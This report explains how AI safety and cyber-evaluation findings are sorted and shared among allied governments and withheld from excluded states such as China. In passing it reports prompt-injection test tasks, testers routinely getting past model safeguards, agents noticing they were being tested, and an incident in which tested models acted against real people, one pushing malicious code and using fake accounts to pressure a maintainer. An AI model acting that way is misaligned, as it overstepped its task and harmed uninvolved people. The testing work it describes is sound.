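# Sharing AI safety information only among allies, and how excluded states perceive it

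## What AI safety information is and who shares it

AI safety information is what governments and companies know about the dangers of advanced AI models: what harm a model could help someone do, how it fails, how well its safeguards work, and what went wrong in incidents. A single result is called a safety finding. Developers and government testers publish many findings and share others privately. Some governments share the most sensitive ones with allies but withhold them from rivals, especially China.

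A finding from 2026 shows why someone might want to limit who receives AI safety information. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, the company was sure Astra had this ability. Experts had set the model to work on a browser and an operating system already hardened against attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, its level for models that can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

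The people who maintain the software have the clearest claim to this information because they write the repairs. OpenAI said it was reporting to maintainers two flaws that Astra had found and used in a separate test. National cyber agencies would also like time to prepare, as would the agencies of allied countries and presumably China's, since Chinese banks and hospitals use browsers too. In August OpenAI said publicly that the ability might exist. For the testing itself, it promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations, which it did not name.

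### One finding, three uses

Suppose a government receives the full test report on such a model, with the flaws, the attack, the tools and instructions that the testers supplied, and the score. Its cyber-defence agency can warn power companies and press for repairs, while its intelligence service can exploit the flaws until the repairs arrive. If the report reaches a competing developer, that company can copy the testers' method of drawing the skill out of a model (called capability elicitation) and see how far behind its own product is. Removing the details that help the intelligence service or the competitor would also make the report less useful for defence, because defenders often need the same details as attackers.

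Even a simple comparison of models can be useful for both security and commercial competition. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skill of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use that figure to estimate how long they have to prepare before a capability becomes widely available, since anyone can download an open model and run it. A trade ministry can use it to judge how its country's developers rank against their rivals. Both models come from Chinese developers, which suggests that Chinese laboratories will probably reach a given dangerous capability within months, whether or not anyone shares a finding about it with them. Chinese institutions will then have to defend themselves against it.

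Some AI safety findings help defenders because they are public. On December 1, 2026, after OpenAI had released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the British institute published its tests of the two models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes a network whose security design had passed a review and in which the testers had planted no way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users would not see the same behaviour. In April the institute had reported a much smaller feat by Claude Mythos Preview, the first completed attack on a small and weakly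 defended simulated network. Anthropic kept that model from general release because of its hacking skill, as Help Net Security reported in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Constantin (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that after the December result Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience at once, and readers in any country could follow that advice.

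### The institutes and their access

The British tester is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists three jobs for such bodies: technical research, guidance for companies and public agencies, and testing of models in cooperation with the companies that build them. It is unusual for one public body to do all three. CSIS explains that governments needed their own people for each job because AI was developing very fast and safety research had left many questions open.

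Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce.

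These two see more than their counterparts elsewhere mainly because developers give them early access to models. In pre-release testing, a government or outside body examines a model before its developer releases it, and most of the leading developers are American. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported more than 40 CAISI evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and noted that developers also supply versions with weakened safeguards. Without those versions, an outsider testing a model trained to refuse hacking requests may badly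 underestimate what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

CAISI also has ties to national security agencies that most safety institutes lack. In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a taskforce, led by the American institute, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence. Its members would test models for nuclear, biological and cyber risks, and for conventional military capabilities. The department said the taskforce was meant both to stop adversaries from misusing American AI and to maintain American leadership in developing it. Because of this mix, a foreign government would have trouble telling which of the taskforce's work was for safety.

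Britain has wide but insecure access to frontier models. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them before their release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It works closely with its American counterpart under a memorandum that the two governments signed in April 2024. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares how often Kimi K3 and other models could build a complete attack from a known flaw.

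### From Seoul to San Francisco

The institutes have had their own network since May 21, 2024, when leaders met by video at the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to Bletchley. Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They spoke of openness, transparency and reciprocity, and of a network "among key partners". Their list of possible joint steps included monitoring incidents, building tests, and sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate". The list also included research security practices to protect the work from leaks or theft.

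China attended the summit but signed neither this statement nor the ministers' statement of the following day. Its absence from the first was the hosts' choice and from the second its own, so it would be misleading to describe both as exclusions or both as refusals. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* records that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, and Landi (2024), in *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests*, reported that China had no representative at the leaders' session that agreed the network. Chinese officials did attend the ministers' meeting in Seoul on May 22, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The Independent reported that China joined the talks but did not sign. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe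 AI risks*, ministers said that they looked forward to further engagement with China.

The network first met on November 21, 2024, in San Francisco, with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had joined without signing the founding statement, while Germany and Italy, which had signed it in Seoul, did not become separate members.

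In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) the members set out four areas of work:

- research, including sharing the most relevant results "as appropriate";
- testing, which may include joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate";
- guidance, meaning shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test, "where appropriate";
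- inclusion, meaning sharing information and technical tools with countries in all regions, "where appropriate".

All four carry the qualifier, which lets each government decide what to share and with whom, so membership alone does not entitle a member to any particular finding. An American official could withhold a result from Kenya or France without breaking any promise.

The first joint test was correspondingly low-risk. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had already released, on its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method can change results, which is useful and safe to publish. In the same fact sheet, the Department of Commerce announced both this joint exercise by the ten governments and the national-security taskforce,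 in which American agencies would study weapons risks among themselves.

### The network now

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members. The new name fits a narrower focus on measuring AI well.

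The members have agreed less about sharing. They hold that evaluators should explain their methods clearly enough for others to repeat a test. But explaining a method openly can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share and what to withhold among the questions the members had not yet settled. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would continue to advocate within the group for both sound measurement and "U.S. interests".

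The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, which tells independent evaluators how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. They have not settled how much evaluators should disclose, and Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency with room for "selective disclosure". *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, summarises the proposal. Evaluators would state a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as data on weapons or cyberattacks and ways to get past safeguards. The proposal covers only what the public may see. To decide which governments may see the rest, the members sort findings by sensitivity and use narrower channels.

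An allied channel is any arrangement for sharing safety findings among allied governments but not with others. The network is a weak example, since much of its known output is public and not all its members are treaty allies. Direct exchange between the American and British institutes is a stronger example. For any given channel, the included states are those whose governments receive findings through it, and all others are excluded states.

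### Three positions outside

Exclusion means different things to different states. China is a rival, and allied governments keep findings from it because they fear how it would use them. China has since set up its own safety body, which is not a member of the network.

India, Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, but none of them belongs to the network. Its members even chose to hold their next meeting at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. These four governments can read the published guides and may benefit from the promise of inclusion, but they have to guess how much else the members exchange. They are more likely to complain of being neglected than of being targeted, because nobody has named them as the threat.

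An ally can also have only partial access to a channel. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "Because they're American companies". By October 11 the administration had dropped its request that developers not give Britain new models before release, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain coordinated the network throughout, but that role did not guarantee it early access to the models, the source of the newest findings.

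### Reassurance and suspicion

In international relations, reassurance is a fall in one government's estimate of how likely it is that another intends to harm it or take advantage of it, and suspicion is a rise in that estimate. If Washington sends Tokyo an early warning about an AI model, Japanese officials may think the United States is less likely to exploit them. If Beijing learns that the warning went only to Tokyo, Chinese officials may become more suspicious of the United States.

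A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or observation, meant to reduce fear and misjudgement between states. One example is announcing military exercises in advance. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, even if the first state has no wish to attack. Private testing can easily create this dilemma. For example, two governments study what a model can break into so that they can defend their own networks, but a third sees them secretly learning how to break into its networks.

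A single closed exchange can reassure the governments in it and alarm those left out. If the United States and Britain share a finding and China learns only that they did so, does Chinese suspicion grow by more than the allies are reassured? If it does, can the allies tell Beijing enough to reduce that suspicion while withholding the dangerous details?

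## How findings are sorted and passed between governments

Most safety findings begin when a developer gives an institute access to a model. The institute tests the model, and officials judge how sensitive the results are. The officials then decide who else may receive the results and how recipients may use them. Companies and governments can impose limits at every step, so an ally may receive only a small part of what the testers learned.

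### Access and testing

In the United States, security agencies are involved from the start. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Staff from across government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the national-security taskforce that CAISI leads. By May 2026, the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

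NIST also expects the agreements to give officials a clear picture of "the state of international AI competition", so the same tests inform both safety and trade policy. The announcement contains no terms for passing results to foreign governments. But when the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it planned to work with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the companies, FedScoop reported.

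A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added another way for the American government to see models early. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The government must accept terms on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure.

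Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated aims are secure innovation and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order has no criteria for choosing partners. The order also does not mention allied governments, so a foreign institute could not tell from the text whether it might qualify. The administration completed its voluntary testing framework by early August, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), which cited Reuters.

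Britain's AI Security Institute described its testing in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It chooses which models to test partly by how much computing power went into training them and how many people are likely to have access to them. Its methods include automated question sets, attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much more harm a person could do with a model than with an internet search. A single test can therefore produce a score, a set of questions, a record of everything the model did, and a working way around its safeguards.

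AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential because someone who knew them could manipulate the tests. For example, a developer could train a model on the questions. This is a reason to withhold details even from friendly countries. AISI publishes only some of its results and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It shares findings with developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards, and the UK government says AISI also coordinates with the National Cyber Security Centre.

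The testing software is less sensitive. AISI already offered Inspect, a free toolkit for building evaluations, and announced in June 2026 that it was releasing more of the software behind its tests. Another institute can use these tools to write its own hacking test without seeing AISI's.

### Sorting the information

Governments have published little about how they decide which AI findings to share. A researcher, Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposed a scheme for the British and American institutes. It starts from information that would be useful to share because it could bring the network's members closer to agreement, build trust among them or help them do more. Officials then ask two questions:

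- Does the information include sensitive or proprietary material?
- If it leaked, could it advance capability research, which makes AI more powerful, or increase risks to national security?

The answer to each question can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information with the network by default. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it from the network for now. Otherwise, at least one answer is unclear, and officials decide case by case according to their country's priorities. Of the nine possible pairs of answers, one leads to sharing, three to a case-by-case decision and five to withholding.

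The scheme is cautious partly because safety research and capability research overlap. If findings leaked, others could learn how the testers elicit a model's capabilities. Research that makes a model safer can also make it more reliable, which a competitor would value.

Thurnherr gives the three resulting classes informal names and sorts common kinds of information into them:

- **"No Brainers"**, which the institutes should share by default: lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluating models and managing risks, testing software such as Inspect, and definitions of an AI incident.
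- **"Gray Area"**, which needs a case-by-case decision: preliminary research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, detailed testing methods, and test results for models that are already in use, including results from before their release.
- **"High Trust"**, which the institutes should not share with the network by default: test results for models that are still unreleased, access to those models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and proprietary material such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

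The institutes may still share "High Trust" information bilaterally with particular allies. For example, Britain could tell the United States, but not the other members, that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network. Once the model is released, the finding moves to the "Gray Area" and Britain can reconsider telling them.

Using a model's release date to sort findings works less well when only some people can use the model, as with Claude Mythos Preview. That model was neither secret nor widely available, so a test result for it is hard to categorize, but AISI published its result anyway.

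A full report of a break-in at an AI company could show thieves how to steal a model. But if thieves had already taken one, other governments would want to know quickly so they could prepare for its misuse. Thurnherr suggests the institutes might share a less detailed version more widely.

The scheme treats commercial secrets and national security alike. An institute could withhold a finding only because sharing it would upset the company that provided the model, and a foreign government couldn't tell that this was the reason. Thurnherr explains that the institutes need the companies' cooperation, but would need it less if they gained the power to demand information. Thurnherr also warns that the categories are broad, and that test results on one subject may be much more sensitive than results on another.

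### Choosing the recipients

A government also has to decide which countries it trusts with each kind of information. Just before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three levels of membership:

| Level | Who could join | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups and use everything shared across the network |
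| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some shared material and follow decisions without a vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise on particular projects and use selected material |

Even core members would not see everything. Adan and colleagues suggest that it might be best to share methods for evaluating national security risks only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have suitable security. These evaluations often involve classified information, and the methods could help someone misuse a model. A country could therefore vote on the network's priorities without ever learning how the British and Americans test a model's hacking skill. Thurnherr is less restrictive about detailed testing methods in general and would decide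 case by case whether to share them.

Adan and colleagues also argue against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Wider access could let more institutes run their own tests and leave companies with fewer separate arrangements to manage. But the information might reach rivals or countries with weaker cybersecurity, and companies might stop volunteering it if they knew it would be shared widely. The network also has little influence over companies, whereas the American and British governments can put pressure on those based in their countries. One member, the European Union's AI Office, has significant regulatory powers, so a developer might worry that test results on its models would be used as evidence against it.

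They propose two possible roles for China. Its government could become an associate member, and the core members would need to work with it only where their interests overlap. Or the network could admit particular Chinese scientists and institutions as observers. Candidates include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute; a governance institute at Tsinghua University; and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank that runs its own AI evaluations.

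Chinese participants could begin with a short project, such as designing one kind of safety test, so that a failure of cooperation would affect only that project. They would receive only selected material and would presumably not see the security evaluations, since China has no intelligence-sharing relationship with the leading members. The proposal would therefore teach Chinese experts something about how the network works, but little about what its members have found in the most dangerous areas.

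### Classification, markings and consent

Governments already have rules for sharing secrets with some allies and not others. They classify information by how much damage its disclosure could do. In the American system, information is Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Readers need a security clearance for the document's level and a reason to see it. Classifying a report can keep it from friendly institutes as well as rivals, because an institute without cleared staff and secure computers cannot receive a Secret report even if everyone involved wants to share it.

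A release marking lists the countries whose officials may read a document. "REL TO USA, GBR" on an American document means the United States may release it to Britain. A Canadian official could not read that document, even with the highest clearance. "FVEY" stands for the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. "NOFORN" means no foreign national may see the document.

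Markings that list who may read a document exclude everyone else. The same marking excludes China, India and Kenya, whether or not the report's author thought about any of them. A Chinese official who learned of the marking could not tell from it whether the author regarded China as a threat.

Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the government that supplied it. Suppose Britain's AISI sends the US CAISI a report under this rule, and Canada's institute asks CAISI for a copy. CAISI has to ask the British government first, even though all three governments are close allies. If CAISI copies a paragraph of the British report into its own report, the rule still applies to that paragraph, so CAISI must remove it or get permission before sending the report to anyone else.

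The rule makes governments more willing to share. British officials can tell the Americans something without having to trust every country that the Americans trust. But it can also delay urgent warnings. If a report combines material from three governments, someone may have to contact all of them before telling a fourth that its power stations are at risk.

### Agreements and company contracts

Safety institutes also have agreements with each other, which are usually much less detailed than the rules for classified documents. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the British and American institutes intend under their 2024 memorandum to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. The two governments also planned staff exchanges and at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

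The condition about contracts matters because much of the information belongs to companies. A finding with no state secrets might still reveal something a developer told AISI in confidence about its model. AISI would then need to check its agreement with the developer before sending the finding to CAISI. If the agreement requires the developer's permission, the developer can block the exchange even when both governments want it.

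Britain has made similar arrangements with other countries. In May 2026 it agreed to share information on new AI capabilities, risks and testing practices with Australia, which was still setting up its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research and support for the international network. The overview does not mention intelligence channels, although both countries belong to the Five Eyes. In June, Britain and Germany issued a statement on working together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI.

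Information-sharing agreements are useful only if an institute has findings to share. AISI's findings depend partly on early access to American models, which the White House briefly tried to limit in autumn 2026.

### The public record on the Five Eyes

Britain and Canada made the clearest official reference to sharing AI findings through an intelligence channel on October 13, 2026, when they renewed their partnership on AI security. They promised to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They also planned regular exchanges on what frontier models can do. The announcement describes the two governments' intentions and does not show that any finding has yet passed through those channels.

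In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies had already warned publicly that new AI models would transform both cyberattack and defence within months. They told organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and prepare for break-ins. Their statement names no model and includes no test results, so it shows that the agencies agreed on the danger but not how they reached that view. They might have relied on shared secret evaluations, their own separate work or the results that AISI had published in April.

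Some agencies are close to both the AI tests and the intelligence partnership. The NSA belongs to CAISI's taskforce, decides which models the executive order covers and signed the June statement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which also signed it, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The partnership between the NSA and GCHQ dates from the 1940s. If AISI gives the centre a worrying result, British officials already have a secure way to send it to the Americans.

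It is reasonable to assume that the two agencies sometimes share results, especially about hacking, which both deal with every day, but the public record does not confirm this. It also does not show whether the United States shares scores from its classified tests, or whether New Zealand receives as much as Britain. Company contracts or a "NOFORN" marking could stop a particular result from leaving the country that produced it.

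### The path of one finding

A real finding from AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview can show how the different levels of access might work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a large improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with a foothold in a small, undefended company network and tries to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

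The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

AISI made those figures public. The rest of the path in the table is hypothetical. It follows the rules and proposals above, but there is no public evidence that the finding was handled this way.

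| Recipient | What it could learn | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A full account of each attempt, including where the model got stuck | A general British statement that developers use AISI's findings |
| AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre | The same account, and which kinds of British network are most at risk | That the two bodies coordinate, and any advice they publish |
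| CAISI and American security agencies | Scores, methods and perhaps the full account, if British rules and Anthropic's contract allow it | A summary of the 2024 memorandum |
| Cyber agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand | A report marked for the Five Eyes, with signs of an attack that defenders should look for | The general warning of June 2026 and Britain's October plan with Canada |
| Network members outside the Five Eyes, such as France, Japan and Kenya | Scores and an outline of the method, perhaps only after publication | The network's public guides to testing |
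| A country with associate membership, under the 2024 proposal | Selected results and general advice on running similar tests | Whatever its working group publishes |
| A Chinese laboratory with observer status, under the same proposal | Standards for designing and reporting a test | Whatever its project publishes |
| The public, including the Chinese government | The published scores, a description of the test and the effect of a larger budget | All of it |

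The full account would help a defender much more than the score. If it shows how the model moved from an employee's computer to the server that holds everyone's passwords, a cyber agency could tell companies to watch for that sequence of actions. From the score alone, the agency would know that the threat had grown but not where to look. An attacker would also learn more from the full account, so Britain might mark it for only a few countries.

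Chinese officials could learn a good deal about the model from the score, but they could not tell whether Canada had received the full account, a short warning or nothing beyond the public post, because the public documents would look the same in each case. They also could not tell when the allies had learned of the result. A government that heard before publication would have had extra time to protect its networks or to look for ways to use the technique itself.

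AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. The model's name had not changed, so an outsider relying on the April figures would have underestimated the newer version until AISI published the new ones.

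## What allied governments gain from sharing, and when access fails

A government can gain three things when an ally shares safety findings with it: time to prepare for a dangerous model, better tests of its own, and evidence that the ally is not hiding dangers. This evidence reassures most directly, because a government can learn a lot from an ally without changing its view of the ally's intentions. An early warning may also reassure, since an ally that wanted to exploit a flaw would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

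Allies do most of their sharing in private. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Public evidence of this sharing comes mostly from joint tests that governments chose to publish and from a dispute in autumn 2026 that reached the press.

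### The network's joint tests

Members of the international network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Test | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, with advice from other members | One model's mathematics, reading and performance in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
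| July 2025 | The same nine members, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom | How safely models act when they can use software tools, and how to measure their hacking ability |

The 2024 test shows most clearly how sharing improves methods. The three institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. The scores differed because of the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and limits on how much the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

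American, British and Singaporean testers gave a model the same reading test, which included some questions with no answer, and got different scores for reasons other than mistakes. The American testers refined their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. The British and Singaporean testers used basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5. A government that saw only the British score would have underestimated what the model could do. With a hacking test, a similar underestimate might lead officials to decide that their hospitals did not need a warning.

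The 2025 tests involved more countries. The February test was meant to build a shared way to test models across many languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). By July the members had moved on to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a trap. For example, a file the user asked the agent to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

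Singapore ran these tests, and the other institutes translated tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in their own languages. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two models behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller in about 14% to 35%. In the February test, which used ordinary conversations, the best results were about 99%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, and each result comes from a single run of 156 tasks per language.

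The participants learned more about testing than about the models. The two AI judges disagreed with human judges on about 23% and 28% of tasks, usually because the AI judges were more lenient. When a task told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the AI judges classed the request as harmless. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One created false personal data as asked, then advised using "such simulations" responsibly. Knowing about both problems would help an institute that plans to grade its tests automatically.

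Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models public hacking challenges and varied the settings. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. But the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

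These tests gave governments little early warning. The participants used mostly public test questions and several models that anyone could download, and they treated the scores as less important than the methods. Singapore's institute let two partners find the fault in its work, which is some evidence of openness. But admitting a mistake about school mathematics carries very little risk, and a government might be less open about a finding on weapons.

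The published lists of participants for both 2025 tests also leave out the United States, which has the widest access to unreleased models. It stayed in the network and hosted the December 2025 meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives CAISI's aims there as technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". An ally could share these aims without knowing what the Americans were finding in their own tests.

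### Joint American and British evaluations

The American and British institutes have worked together on models before their public release. In autumn 2024 they both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on October 22. They published a summary on November 19, so the two governments knew the results at least four weeks before anyone who relied on that summary. That includes the other members of the network, unless someone told them privately.

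The institutes ran separate tests on the same subjects, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

- **Hacking:** The model solved 32.5% of the American challenges, slightly fewer than the best earlier model's 35%. On British challenges at apprentice level it solved 36%, against 29% for the best earlier model.
- **Software and AI development:** In American tests of how much it could improve another AI model, it scored 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model. In British tests it completed 66% of software tasks, against 64%.
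- **Safeguards:** The Americans got past them in most cases with publicly available methods. The British, who also used private methods, could get past them routinely.
- **Biology:** In the American tests the model performed about as well as earlier models and usually well below human experts. With specialist software tools it sometimes did better than the experts. The British institute chose not to publish its findings.

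Separate tests let each government check the other. If the Americans had told Britain that the safeguards were strong, British testers could have compared that claim with their own results. Such tests are better evidence of openness than a report that a partner has to take on trust. The biology results are weaker evidence, because an outsider cannot tell whether Britain gave the Americans the findings it kept from the public.

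The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way before its release. Their December report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

In July 2026 the institutes evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot released it on July 16 and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. The institutes published their assessment on July 23, which gave defenders perhaps four days to prepare before attackers could run their own copies. NIST reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts. In a test on flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the best models did in about 20 of 41 cases. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

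The institutes called these results preliminary, partly because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. They still agreed on a common assessment within a week of the release. But neither government had a reason to hide the dangers of a Chinese model from the other, so their cooperation on Kimi K3 is poor evidence of how open they would be about an American one.

AISI took a greater risk by being open about an incident in its own testing in July 2026. Models that it was testing for hacking ability acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure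 its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found no real-world harm, and Anthropic carried out its own analysis.

This disclosure embarrassed AISI, so allies have some reason to believe the institute would also tell them about other failures. But AISI told everyone, including China, without needing an allied channel.

Early warning has become harder to provide because testers have less time. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get five days. If one government has to wait for another to finish testing, it may not be able to test the model before its release.

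### The dispute over British access

By September 9, 2026, five weeks after AISI disclosed its incident, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had excluded AISI from testing a frontier model. Other companies were still giving the institute early access.

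Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations it had vetted. It said it was coordinating with the U.S. government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible". It did not explain why it had left AISI out, or connect the decision with the institute's findings about Mythos 5.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the U.S. government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the White House made the request partly because the companies are American and partly because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the same policy applied to every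 new frontier model.

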